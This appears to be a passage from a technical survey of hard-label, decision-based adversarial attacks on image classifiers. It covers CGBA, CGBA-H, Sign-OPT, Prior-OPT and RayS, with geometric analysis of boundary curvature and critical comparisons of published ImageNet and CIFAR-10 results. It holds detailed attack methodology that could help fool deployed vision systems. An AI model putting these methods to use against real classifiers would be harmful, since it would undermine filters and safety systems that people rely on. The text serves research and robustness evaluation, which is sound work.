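CGBA's large lead over HopSkipJump is partly due to CGBA drawing its perturbations from low frequencies while HopSkipJump drew from the whole space. On CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues ran every attack in the whole space. Against the 18-layer network PreActResNet-18, CGBA's median perturbation with 1,000 queries was 0.409, 23% smaller than HopSkipJump's 0.531. With 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.135 and 0.140. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA did worse than HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries (78.99 against 64.27) but better with 20,000 (5.38 against 7.99).

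The fairest test of random directions against estimated normals gives both attacks a subspace of the same size. Reza and colleagues did this with 100 ImageNet pictures, again in untargeted attacks and with medians:

| Frequencies kept per colour channel | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 | SurFree, 10,000 | CGBA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $168 \times 168$ | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
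| $56 \times 56$ | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| $28 \times 28$ | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| about $19 \times 19$ | 10.42 | 4.81 | 1.71 | 1.41 |

They also tested $112 \times 112$, but SurFree's medians there are identical to those from the 1,000-picture experiment, so those medians may not come from the same 100 pictures.

In the $56 \times 56$ subspace, SurFree's perturbations are almost twice as long as CGBA's at both budgets, close to the factor of 2.2 that the flat model predicts. The model predicts the same factor for every subspace, but in the largest one SurFree's perturbations are shorter than CGBA's with 1,000 queries. The model also fails on CIFAR-10, where it predicts that CGBA's perturbations will be half as long as SurFree's with 1,000 queries. The measured medians were 0.409 for CGBA and 0.428 for SurFree on PreActResNet-18, and 0.498 for CGBA and 0.493 for SurFree on a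 40-layer wide residual network. Curvature may account for some of the discrepancy, because it makes the normal at the current boundary point a less accurate indication of where the nearest boundary point lies.

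## What changes when the decision boundary is curved?

The searches described so far find the nearest point in their plane only if the boundary is flat. On a curved boundary they can stop short of that point or miss the mislabelled region. How much this matters depends on the radius of curvature relative to the attack's distance from the original image. A boundary with a radius of 10 is almost flat for an attack at distance 1, but strongly curved for one at distance 50.

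### Bending towards the original image or away from it

Suppose the boundary is part of a circle. It bends towards the original image if the circle encloses that image, as in the first section's toy classifier, and away from it if the circle encloses the mislabelled region.

In each of the following two-pixel examples, the original image is at $(0, 0)$ and the nearest boundary point is at $(0, 0.3)$. The attack starts from a boundary point at distance 0.402 and is given the exact normal there.

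- Flat: the boundary is a horizontal line, and the attack starts at $(0.268, 0.3)$.
- Bending towards the image: the correctly labelled region is a disc of radius 0.6 around $(0, -0.3)$, and the attack starts at $(0.36, 0.18)$.
- Bending away: the mislabelled region is a disc of radius 0.3 around $(0, 0.6)$, and the attack starts at $(0.18, 0.36)$.

The table gives the distance after one step of three searches.

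| Search | Flat | Bending towards | Bending away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA, straight along the normal | 0.300 | 0.332 | misses |
| CGBA, along the semicircle | 0.300 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| HopSkipJump's first step | 0.321 | 0.362 | 0.302 |

GeoDA's step is perfect on the flat boundary but fails on the one that bends away. On the curved boundary, the normal at the starting point is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, or 36.9° to the left of straight up. The mislabelled disc extends only 30° to either side of straight up, so a ray along the normal misses it. The ray would have met a flat boundary with the same normal at distance 0.18.

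Reza and colleagues analyse a related failure on a parabola whose nearest point is at distance $h$. They start at distance $2.83h$, where the ray from the original image is tangent to the parabola at 45°. Following the normal direction from the original leads to the starting point's reflection, at the same distance, so an attack like GeoDA would alternate between these two points forever. The semicircle leads to a point at distance $1.12h$. It always crosses the boundary because it starts at a mislabelled image and ends at the correctly labelled original.

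### Do targeted attacks meet more curvature?

An untargeted attack on ImageNet succeeds with any of 999 wrong labels, so the mislabelled region lies all around the correct one. A targeted attack has to enter the region of a single class. If that region is narrow, its boundary bends away from the original image, which makes the attack harder.

Reza's group based this explanation on ten boundary plots, using five images for untargeted attacks and five image pairs for targeted ones. For each plot, they estimated the normal at the first boundary point from 400 labels and traced the boundary in the plane of that normal. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones enclosed narrow, strongly curved regions.

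*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) measured the boundary's curvature on 50 pairs of images per dataset. The method runs CGBA and assumes that the boundary between two successive boundary points is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, and each has a different point nearest to the original image. These nearest points form a curve. Bisection along this curve finds where it meets the real boundary, which determines the circle. The curvature is relative to the current distance, so a value of 2 means that the radius is half that distance.

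The table converts Sun's average logarithms back to curvatures, treating them as natural logarithms.

| Dataset | L2 distance | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0–10 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 10–20 | 11.4 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet | 20–30 | 18.7 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 30–40 | 25.5 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0–1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3–4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |

The targeted boundaries were more curved at every distance, and on ImageNet the difference was very large. The exact values are less reliable. All of the fitted circles curve round the mislabelled side, so a boundary that bends towards the original image would be measured as nearly flat. The estimates also depend on the plane, which the attack chooses using a noisy estimate of the normal. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of labels used to estimate the first normal from 10 to 40 reduced the typical curvature from 6.0 to 4.4.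 If CGBA's search turned by an angle $\gamma$, the fitted curvature can't exceed $2/\sin\gamma$, so a value of 25 is possible only if the search turned by less than about 4.6°.

Ma and colleagues suggested the opposite in 2021, that targeted boundaries are locally smoother. They inferred this from small differences between two versions of their attack, so Sun's measurements are better evidence.

Measured the same way, adversarially trained networks had much flatter boundaries. At distances between 30 and 80, typical curvatures in targeted attacks were 25 to 31 for a standard ResNet-50 and 1 to 11 for three adversarially trained ones. But among defended networks, a flatter boundary doesn't reliably mean greater robustness. Of two wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, the one with 83.7% accuracy under a standard set of attacks had a more curved boundary at every distance than the one with 78.8%.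 Sun also warns against treating curvature as a measure of how fast an attack converges.

### CGBA-H stops partway along the arc

CGBA loses efficiency when the mislabelled region is small compared with its distance from the original image. Near the current boundary point, the semicircle is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original, so it crosses a small region and leaves it at nearly the same distance from the original as where it entered.

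Reza and colleagues designed CGBA-H for this case. It uses the semicircle only to find a point inside the adversarial region. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between the current perturbation and the estimated normal. The attack queries the semicircle at $\theta_t/2$, $\theta_t/4$, $\theta_t/8$ and so on until it gets a wrong label. It then does a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image.

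Suppose the mislabelled disc in the example above shrinks to a radius of 0.06 and both attacks start at $(0.036, 0.552)$, at distance 0.553. The nearest boundary point is at distance 0.540. CGBA reduces the distance to 0.549, achieving 30% of the possible improvement. CGBA-H gets correct labels at 20.3° and 10.1° and a wrong one at 5.1°, then reduces the distance to 0.5415, achieving 88%.

CGBA-H loses little on a flat boundary. Its last failed angle was at least as large as the best one, so the angle it accepts is at least half the best one. For small angles, it therefore shortens the perturbation by at least three quarters as much as CGBA would in the same plane.

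CGBA-H's first candidate, at $\theta_t/2$, lies in the same direction as HopSkipJump's first step. HopSkipJump shortens its initial step with each iteration, while CGBA-H tries this wide turn first in every iteration.

Reza and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures per network, with the same random starting images for every attack. These are the median L2 distances:

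| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| | CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| | CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |
| ViT | HopSkipJump | 61.84 | 27.07 | 15.05 | 8.34 |
| | CGBA | 60.03 | 24.46 | 10.06 | 5.48 |
| | CGBA-H | 42.52 | 16.15 | 8.84 | 4.83 |

On ResNet-50, CGBA-H's perturbations were 29% smaller than CGBA's at 1,000 queries, 48% smaller at 5,000 and 25% smaller at 20,000. Both attacks draw their samples from the same low frequencies, so this comparison isolates the effect of the changed search. Another attack, AHA, centres its random samples on the average of earlier queries. On ResNet-50, its distance was almost as small as CGBA-H's at 1,000 queries (56.55 for AHA) but twice as large at 20,000 (8.23 for AHA).

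CGBA-H's advantage over CGBA depends on the attack's distance from the original image, as the geometry suggests. In targeted attacks on PreActResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 network, CGBA-H's L2 perturbation was much smaller than CGBA's at 1,000 queries (1.257 against 2.012) but slightly larger at 20,000 (0.251 against 0.247). In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, it was slightly smaller at 1,000 queries (5.78 against 6.03) and slightly larger at 20,000 (0.62 against 0.59). Reza and colleagues explain that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attack has moved closer.

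### Tangent Attack's semi-ellipsoid

Tangent Attack has the same weakness when the boundary bends away. Its tangent point may lie so close to the flat estimate of the boundary that the real boundary has curved past it. Halving the hemisphere's radius eventually solves this but also makes the step smaller.

Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a second version that replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid. It keeps the height $R$ along the estimated normal and divides the width by a fixed ratio, 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. This moves the tangent point deeper into the mislabelled side and reduces its sideways movement.

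In the flat two-pixel example from the previous section, with $R = 0.25$, the hemisphere's tangent point is 0.098 beyond the boundary and leads to a perturbation of length 0.326. An ellipsoid with ratio 1.5 puts the tangent point 0.166 beyond the boundary. This is safer if the boundary bends away, but if the boundary is flat, it leads to a longer perturbation, of length 0.348.

The measured difference is small, at most 3% in any of the ImageNet results. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 queries, the ellipsoid lowered the mean distance from 7.79 to 7.62. In targeted attacks on ResNet-101, it raised the mean from 15.41 to 15.63. In a separate test, the ratio hardly affected performance. If boundaries are more curved in targeted attacks, the ellipsoid should have helped most there, but it did slightly better in untargeted attacks.

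### Letting labels decide how far to turn

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) mixes the current direction with the estimated normal, as HopSkipJump does, but sets the proportion by querying labels. It uses bisection to find the mixture whose ray reaches the boundary at the same distance as the current ray, then gives the normal two thirds of its weight in that mixture. The shortest ray to a straight or circular boundary lies midway in angle between two rays of equal length, so the ray found by bisection indicates roughly how far to turn.

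Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack (CDBA) is an attack based on the circle-fitting method. After CGBA's arc search, CDBA continues along the curve of nearest points. On the circular boundary that bends away in the first set of examples, this would reduce the distance from CGBA's 0.314 to the true minimum of 0.300, but it would require a second bisection.

CDBA saves queries by first roughly locating where the arc crosses the decision boundary, then querying one point on the new curve. If the classifier mislabels that point, CDBA bisects along the new curve. Otherwise, it finishes CGBA's search. It also makes only three quarters of the turn calculated from the fitted circles, because full turns sometimes led to a local minimum.

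Sun tested targeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet image pairs. With 1,000 queries, the mean distances were 89.05 for CGBA, 63.91 for CGBA-H and 62.78 for CDBA. With full turns, CDBA reached 64.23, slightly worse than CGBA-H. Almost all of the improvement over CGBA therefore comes without estimating curvature, and CDBA's 2% advantage over CGBA-H is too small to be conclusive with 100 pairs and one network.

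### Searching in a learned latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs CGBA's search in the latent space of an autoencoder instead of in image space. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder $G$ reconstructs the image from that list. These lists form the latent space.

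The attack encodes the original image as $z_s = E(x)$. It then estimates normals and searches semicircles among the latent lists $z$. For every query, it converts $z$ into the image

$$x + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

The submitted image is the original plus the difference between two reconstructions. At $z = z_s$ the difference is zero, so the decoder's blurring doesn't damage the original.

In an attack on one image, this construction fixes $z_s$ and varies only $z$, so the search has at most $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the dimension of the latent space. Khine and colleagues say that the differences expand the search space to up to $2k$ dimensions, but their proof gives that upper bound for the set of all differences between two reconstructions. The semicircle guarantees a shorter step only in latent space, so the L2 norm of the change to the image can still grow.

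They tested the attack, LGC, on 200 pairs of ImageNet images per network, using an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. The table gives median L2 distances for targeted attacks and includes CGBA-H results from Reza's group, who used different images.

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 60.6 | 34.5 | 18.2 |
| | CGBA-H | 74.3 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
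| | LGC | 64.2 | 22.2 | 11.2 |
| | CGBA-H, Reza and colleagues | 56.0 | 21.8 | 9.5 |
| ViT | HopSkipJump | 48.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| | CGBA-H | 49.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| | LGC | 42.3 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| | CGBA-H, Reza and colleagues | 42.5 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

LGC's apparent lead over CGBA-H on ResNet-50 comes from an unusually weak baseline. At 10,000 queries, Khine's group measured a CGBA-H distance more than five times the published one, although their HopSkipJump result agrees with the earlier 17.7. LGC doesn't beat the published CGBA-H medians on ResNet-50 at any of these budgets. On ViT, the two CGBA-H results are similar at 10,000 queries, so LGC's 33% improvement there is more credible.

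At 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, LGC's median perturbation was 11.2, compared with 74.1 for CGBA, its counterpart in image space, but CGBA's published median is 17.3. In untargeted attacks on ViT with the same query budget, LGC's median was about twice CGBA's (2.88 against 1.40). Khine and colleagues accept larger perturbations in some cases because they also want the altered image to look natural.

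The autoencoder is a resource that the query count leaves out. It has learned from a large collection of photographs which changes look natural, whereas CGBA's restriction to low frequencies needs no training. Using the autoencoder is legitimate, since a real attacker could download one, but a comparison at equal query budgets tests the search and the autoencoder together. Running the rival attacks in the same latent space would separate their effects. The autoencoder doesn't have to match the dataset exactly. On Places365, a scene dataset that the autoencoder wasn't trained on, LGC's median after 10,000 queries against a ResNet-50 was 9.0, compared with 22.2 for HopSkipJump.

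A more serious problem is that LGC's starting point can depend on a gradient that labels alone can't supply. The attack encodes an adjusted picture of the target class, and if the resulting image doesn't get the target label, it updates the latent representation with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss. Khine and colleagues don't name the network that supplies this loss. If it is the attacked classifier, those runs aren't hard-label attacks, and if it is a substitute network, they are partly transfer attacks.

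### Curvature or the starting point?

A better starting point helps targeted attacks a great deal. Reza and colleagues tried directions towards 50 pictures of the target class instead of one. In each direction, they queried the point at the best distance so far and bisected only if the classifier gave it the target label. This cut the starting distance from about 85 to less than 55 with roughly 110 extra queries. When CGBA-H started from a single random picture, it needed about 1,000 queries to reach a distance of 56 on ResNet-50. Ma and colleagues also found that Tangent Attack did best when it started from the target-class picture nearest to the original, rather than from a random one or the most distant one.

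The starting point doesn't explain everything. CGBA and CGBA-H started from the same images, but after 1,000 targeted queries on ResNet-50 their medians were 79 and 56. In untargeted attacks their medians were almost equal. The shape of the target region is a likely reason, and Sun's measurements also show more curvature in targeted attacks at equal distances.

Targeted attacks also improve more slowly even after they have made up for a more distant start. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H's untargeted median fell from 5.78 at 1,000 queries to 2.67 at 2,500. Its targeted median fell only from 5.63 at 15,000 queries to 4.03 at 20,000. Curvature may cause this, but the targeted attack may also be approaching a larger minimum perturbation. Any targeted adversarial example is also an untargeted one, so the shortest targeted perturbation cannot be shorter than the shortest untargeted one.

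The two explanations also overlap, because starting closer to the original image makes the same boundary flatter relative to that distance. To separate them, one could start untargeted attacks from the same target-class images and compare their progress with that of the targeted attacks.

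## How do OPT and Sign-OPT minimise the distance along a ray?

OPT and Sign-OPT minimise the ray distance $g(\theta)$ by changing the direction $\theta$, whereas the attacks in the last three sections move from one boundary point to a closer one. Both methods estimate the slope of $g$ from queries and turn $\theta$ to reduce $g$. OPT measures how much the distance changes when the ray turns a little, while Sign-OPT checks only whether it gets shorter.

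### The slope of the ray distance

Gradient descent on $g$ requires $g$ to be differentiable. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that $g$ is differentiable at a direction $\theta$ if the classifier's score difference varies smoothly, the ray reaches the boundary, and the score difference changes at a non-zero rate along the ray at that point.

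The last condition fails if the ray only grazes a mislabelled region. For the mislabelled disc of radius 0.3 from the previous section, centred 0.6 from the original image, the ray distance $g$ rises from 0.3 straight ahead to 0.52 at 30° to either side. Beyond 30°, the ray misses the disc and $g$ jumps to infinity.

On a flat boundary, $g(\theta) = r^*\|\theta\|_2/(w\cdot\theta)$. If $\theta$ has length 1 and alignment $c$ with the normal vector $w$, the gradient is

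$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\frac{r^*}{c^2}\,(w - c\,\theta).$$

The vector $w - c\,\theta$ is the part of the normal perpendicular to the current direction, so turning downhill means turning towards the normal.

### OPT measures differences

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues estimated this gradient by finite differences:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{g(\theta + \beta u_i) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\;u_i .$$

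Each $u_i$ is a random Gaussian vector, and each fraction is the approximate slope of $g$ along it. OPT uses $q = 20$ vectors per step with $\beta = 0.005$, then updates the direction to $\theta - \eta\,\hat g$. It chooses $\eta$ with a line search, which tries several step sizes.

In the two-pixel example from earlier sections, the original image is at $(0,0)$ and a flat boundary lies at distance 0.3 with normal $(0.6, 0.8)$. The current direction is $(1, 0)$, so $g = 0.5$. Adding $0.005u$, where $u = (0, 1)$, changes the direction to $(1, 0.005)$ and reduces $g$ to 0.4967. The estimated slope is $-0.0033/0.005 = -0.66$, close to the true slope of $-0.67$.

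The attacker has to bisect along the new ray to find that the distance fell by 0.0033, because they can't learn this from a single label. The bisection must be precise, since dividing by 0.005 to get the slope multiplies any error by 200. If the measured distance is off by 0.001, the slope is off by 0.2.

Differences are even smaller on a real image, where a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. On a flat ImageNet boundary with alignment 0.1 and $u$ scaled to length 1, the turn typically changes $g$ by about 0.013%. To measure a change this small, OPT's local search from the first section needs about 12 queries per difference.

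### Sign-OPT needs one query per direction

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues replaced each difference with its sign, which takes one query at the old distance along the new ray:

$$s_i = \text{sign}\big(g(\theta+\beta u_i) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f\!\left(x + g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta+\beta u_i}{\|\theta+\beta u_i\|_2}\right) = y,\\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the attacker queries the image at distance 0.5 along $(1, 0.005)$. This image lies just beyond the boundary and gets a wrong label, so $g$ is smaller in this direction and $s = -1$. In a targeted attack, $s = -1$ when the query returns the target label.

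The update then averages the signed vectors:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} s_i\,u_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\hat g .$$

Sign-OPT uses $Q = 200$ vectors per step. Other values of $Q$ led to the same final perturbations, but small values gave noisy estimates and large ones made each step slow. After each step, the attack runs one binary search to find the new $g(\theta)$, which the next 200 queries all use. If this distance is slightly too long, the queried images all lie beyond the boundary and every sign is $-1$. Estimates of the boundary's normal vector fail in the same way when the sampling is centred off the boundary.

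Cheng and his co-authors also tried to estimate the gradient more accurately from the same signs. Their variant SVM-OPT finds the shortest vector whose inner products with all the $u_i$ have the observed signs and a minimum size, which is the problem a support vector machine solves. It performed almost identically to Sign-OPT, because a few hundred random vectors on a large image are nearly perpendicular to one another, and for perpendicular vectors of equal length the solution points in the same direction as Sign-OPT's average.

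Another test supports the claim that the saving comes from the one-query sign. ZO-SignSGD, an optimiser for score-based attacks, keeps only the sign of each entry of its gradient estimate. It was inefficient on this problem when it used bisection, and switching to one-query signs greatly reduced the number of queries it needed. It was still slower than Sign-OPT, which keeps the sizes of the entries.

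### Queries for one step

The table shows the number of queries needed for one gradient estimate and the estimate's typical alignment with the true gradient, calculated for a smooth $g$ and very small changes in direction. Both attacks evaluate $g$ a few more times in the line search.

| | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 20 | 200 |
| Queries per direction | about 12 | 1 |
| Queries per estimate | about 240 | 200 |
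| Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Alignment, ImageNet | 0.012 | 0.029 |

A step of Sign-OPT is therefore hardly cheaper than a step of OPT, but its direction is about 2.5 times better aligned. With $q$ exact slopes, the squared alignment averages about $q/d$. For $Q$ signs along perpendicular random directions, Ma and colleagues derived

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{alignment}^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(Q-1)+1\right),$$

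or about $0.64\,Q/d$. A sign is worth 64% of an exact slope and takes a twelfth of the queries, so each query adds about 7.6 times as much squared alignment. Squared alignment is what accumulates from step to step on a flat boundary, so the flat model predicts that Sign-OPT needs about 7.6 times fewer queries.

### The same labels as a normal estimate

Let $x_B$ be the boundary point on the current ray. For a small turn, the image that Sign-OPT queries is approximately

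$$x_B + g(\theta)\,\beta\,\big(u - (u\cdot\theta)\,\theta\big).$$

Sign-OPT adds a small random perturbation to a boundary point and records the label, as HopSkipJump does when it estimates the normal. The one difference is that Sign-OPT's perturbations have no component along the ray, because every queried image lies at the same distance from the original. On a flat boundary, the label gives the sign of $(w - c\,\theta)\cdot u$ instead of the sign of $w \cdot u$. The attacker loses information about one of 150,528 dimensions, the direction $\theta$, which the update already contains.

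The updates also match, since Sign-OPT changes the current direction by adding a multiple of the normal's component perpendicular to it. Unlike HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT uses a line search to choose how far to turn.

Cheng and colleagues found that HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT performed similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a shorter perturbation. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a larger variance in HopSkipJump's estimate. But in both attacks each query contributes a random vector multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, so the variance should be nearly the same. The line search seems a likelier reason. In 2025, Ma and colleagues found the same pattern on ViT, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The mean distance for untargeted attacks was 37.8 for HopSkipJump and 51.1 for Sign-OPT with 1,000 queries, and 5.6 and 4.6 with 10,000.

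### What the convergence theorems guarantee

OPT's theorem assumes that the gradient of $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. For a target accuracy $\tau$, it also requires $\beta$ to be at most of order $\tau/(dL)$ and the bisection error to be of order $\beta\tau^2$. The average squared length of the gradient then falls below $\tau^2$ within order $d/\tau^2$ iterations. A small gradient shows that the direction is nearly stationary, but it may be near a local minimum rather than the global one.

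Sign-OPT's theorem makes the same smoothness assumption. It also assumes that the gradient's length has an upper limit and that the errors of the gradient estimates have a symmetric distribution with one peak. With suitably small steps and turns, after $T$ iterations,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta)\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt Q}\right).$$

The first term vanishes as the attack runs, but the second doesn't depend on $T$. With 200 directions per step on ImageNet, $d/\sqrt Q$ is about 10,600, and making it small would take more than $d^2$ directions. So at the settings people use, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack reaches a stationary direction.

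The assumed limit on the gradient is also very loose early in an attack. On a flat boundary, the gradient's length is $r^*\sqrt{1-c^2}/c^2$, which is about $150{,}000\,r^*$ for a typical random direction on ImageNet.

### The reported saving

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2019 that Sign-OPT consistently needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. They used 100 images from each dataset, with small networks of four convolutional layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. These are the untargeted L2 distances on ResNet-50:

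| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The paper labels these figures as averages, but they are probably medians, since Sign-OPT's success rate with 30,000 queries was exactly 50% at a limit of 3.0.

Sign-OPT did better with 30,000 queries than OPT did with 160,000, so it cut the number of queries by a factor of more than five. On the small networks, it did better with 4,000 queries than OPT did with 14,000 on MNIST and 12,000 on CIFAR-10, a factor of at least three. The flat model's factor of 7.6 is in the reported range.

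Sign-OPT's saving on ImageNet is measured against a weak result for OPT. OPT reached a median distance of 16.77 here with 30,000 queries, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, shown in the first section's table, it reached 5.26 on a ResNet-50 with only 20,000. The images and settings may have differed, but Sign-OPT's lead would be much smaller against the stronger OPT result.

### Adding gradients from a substitute network

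Random directions are poorly aligned with the gradient on large images, so Ma and colleagues added directions from a substitute network whose weights the attacker has. The attacker follows the current ray to the substitute's decision boundary and computes the gradient of the substitute's score difference there. This vector is parallel to the gradient of the substitute's ray distance, and computing it requires no queries to the attacked classifier.

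Prior-Sign-OPT treats the substitute's gradient like one more random vector and multiplies it by a sign found with one query. Even a good gradient therefore gets no more weight than each of the 199 random vectors. If the substitute's gradient were exactly right, the combined estimate would still have an alignment of only $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$ with the true gradient.

Prior-OPT gives it a measured weight. It first combines the random vectors into one vector $v$ of length 1, using one-query signs. With $p$ for the substitute's gradient, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to $v$, the estimate is

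$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\beta p)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,p + \frac{g(\theta+\beta v)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,v .$$

Computing the two differences by bisection takes about 24 extra queries per step, but it gives a useless substitute a weight near zero and a good one most of the weight.

Suppose the substitute's gradient has an alignment of 0.1 with the true gradient on ImageNet. With 200 directions, the paper's formulas give an alignment of about 0.029 for Sign-OPT, 0.036 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.104 for Prior-OPT. An attacker without a substitute would need about 2,400 labels per step to reach 0.1.

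The benefit depends on how much the substitute resembles the attacked network. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. When an attack uses only one substitute, that substitute is always ResNet-50. Swin is a transformer, and four of its five substitutes include transformer layers.

| Attack | Substitutes | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
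|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 21.24 | 4.75 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 1 | 18.73 | 3.02 | 52.88 | 9.25 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 7.10 | 2.16 | 39.45 | 9.63 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 5 | 14.20 | 1.95 | 32.23 | 3.47 |
| Prior-OPT | 5 | 5.40 | 1.61 | 12.07 | 2.58 |

With 10,000 queries and ResNet-50 as its substitute model, Prior-OPT reduced the mean perturbation by 55% on ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, but by only 3% on Swin.

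A substitute network can also make the attack worse. In targeted attacks on ViT with 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT with two substitutes had a mean distance of 12.65, compared with 8.27 for Sign-OPT. The alignment formulas cover only a single estimate, so they don't rule this out. In a targeted attack, the current ray may also never enter the substitute network's region for the target class. The attack then has to compute the gradient for some other class.

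When two attacks have the same query budget but only one has a substitute, differences in their results no longer reflect the search method alone. The substitute should matter most at small budgets, where the labels provide little information. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, report that an attack guided by a substitute succeeded about five times as often as its competitors, especially with 100 and 250 queries. At those budgets, the substitute probably provides most of the useful information about which direction to search.

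*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of its attack with and without substitutes, which makes the two effects easier to separate. ARS-OPT, the version without substitutes, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It keeps a running record of earlier estimates and measures the slope at a direction partway towards that record. In targeted attacks on Swin with 20,000 queries, this reduced the mean distance from 19.95 to 6.96, but in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with 10,000 queries, the mean rose from 8.79 to 9.30.

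Their best untargeted result on Inception-v4 was 3.05, using two substitutes. Without substitutes, their best version sampled from a subspace and reached 3.92, worse than QEBA's 3.66. But in targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the same version beat every other method in the comparison on both networks.

Xu's group also proved that an idealised form of the attack converges faster than Sign-OPT, with an error of order $1/T^2$ instead of $(\ln T)/T$. The proof assumes that the ray distance $g$ is convex, but $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, and a convex function with that property must be constant.

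The choice of substitute can also change how robust one classifier appears relative to another, although any adversarial example found with a substitute's help is valid. With 10,000 queries, Swin's mean perturbation was 2.1 times as long as ResNet-101's under Sign-OPT, 4.5 times under Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as the substitute, and 1.6 times under Prior-OPT with five substitutes chosen for each network.

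## How do sign-based attacks search for a perturbation?

Sign-based attacks minimise the ray distance, as OPT and Sign-OPT do, but only over directions $\theta$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker submits images of the form $x + r\theta$, and in this section $g(\theta)$ is the smallest $r$ that changes the label. This distance is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt d$ times as large. Pixels with values near 0 or 1 may move by less than $r$, because values must stay within that range. The attacks differ mainly in their initial sign pattern and in how they choose and evaluate changes to it.

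### Why search only the corners?

An L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ allows every perturbation inside a cube of side $2\epsilon$, and the patterns $\epsilon\theta$ are the corners of that cube. The cube has $2^d$ corners, too many to try one by one on a real image.

On a flat boundary, searching only the corners is enough to find the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary, because that perturbation is a multiple of $\text{sign}(w)$. The corners are also enough whenever the score difference $S$ (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score) is a convex function of the image, as it is for every linear classifier. A convex function reaches its maximum over a cube at a corner, so if any perturbation in the cube changes the label, some corner does too.

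This guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Suppose a two-pixel image is at $(0, 0)$ and the classifier mislabels the points in a disc of radius 0.1 around $(0.4, 0)$. The perturbation $(0.3, 0)$ reaches the disc, but all four sign directions are diagonal and miss it.

Researchers disagree about how strong the case is for searching only corners. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) states that earlier work proved the corners optimal. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites only an observation that perturbations from two white-box attacks, FGSM and projected gradient descent, often end at corners. This is weak evidence, because an FGSM perturbation is a corner by construction, and projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit usually steps along the gradient's signs too. An adversarial example at a corner is as valid as any other, but when a sign-based attack fails,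 it has not searched the rest of the cube.

### RayS flips blocks of signs

The simplest search flips one sign at a time and keeps the flip if $g$ falls. RayS, from Chen and Gu, flips whole blocks first:

1. Start with $+1$ everywhere and bisect to find $g$.
2. Divide the list of pixel values into two equal blocks. Flip every sign in the first block and keep the change if it shortens $g$, then do the same with the second.
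3. Cut each block in half and repeat, until the blocks are single values, $g$ is within the limit or the queries run out.

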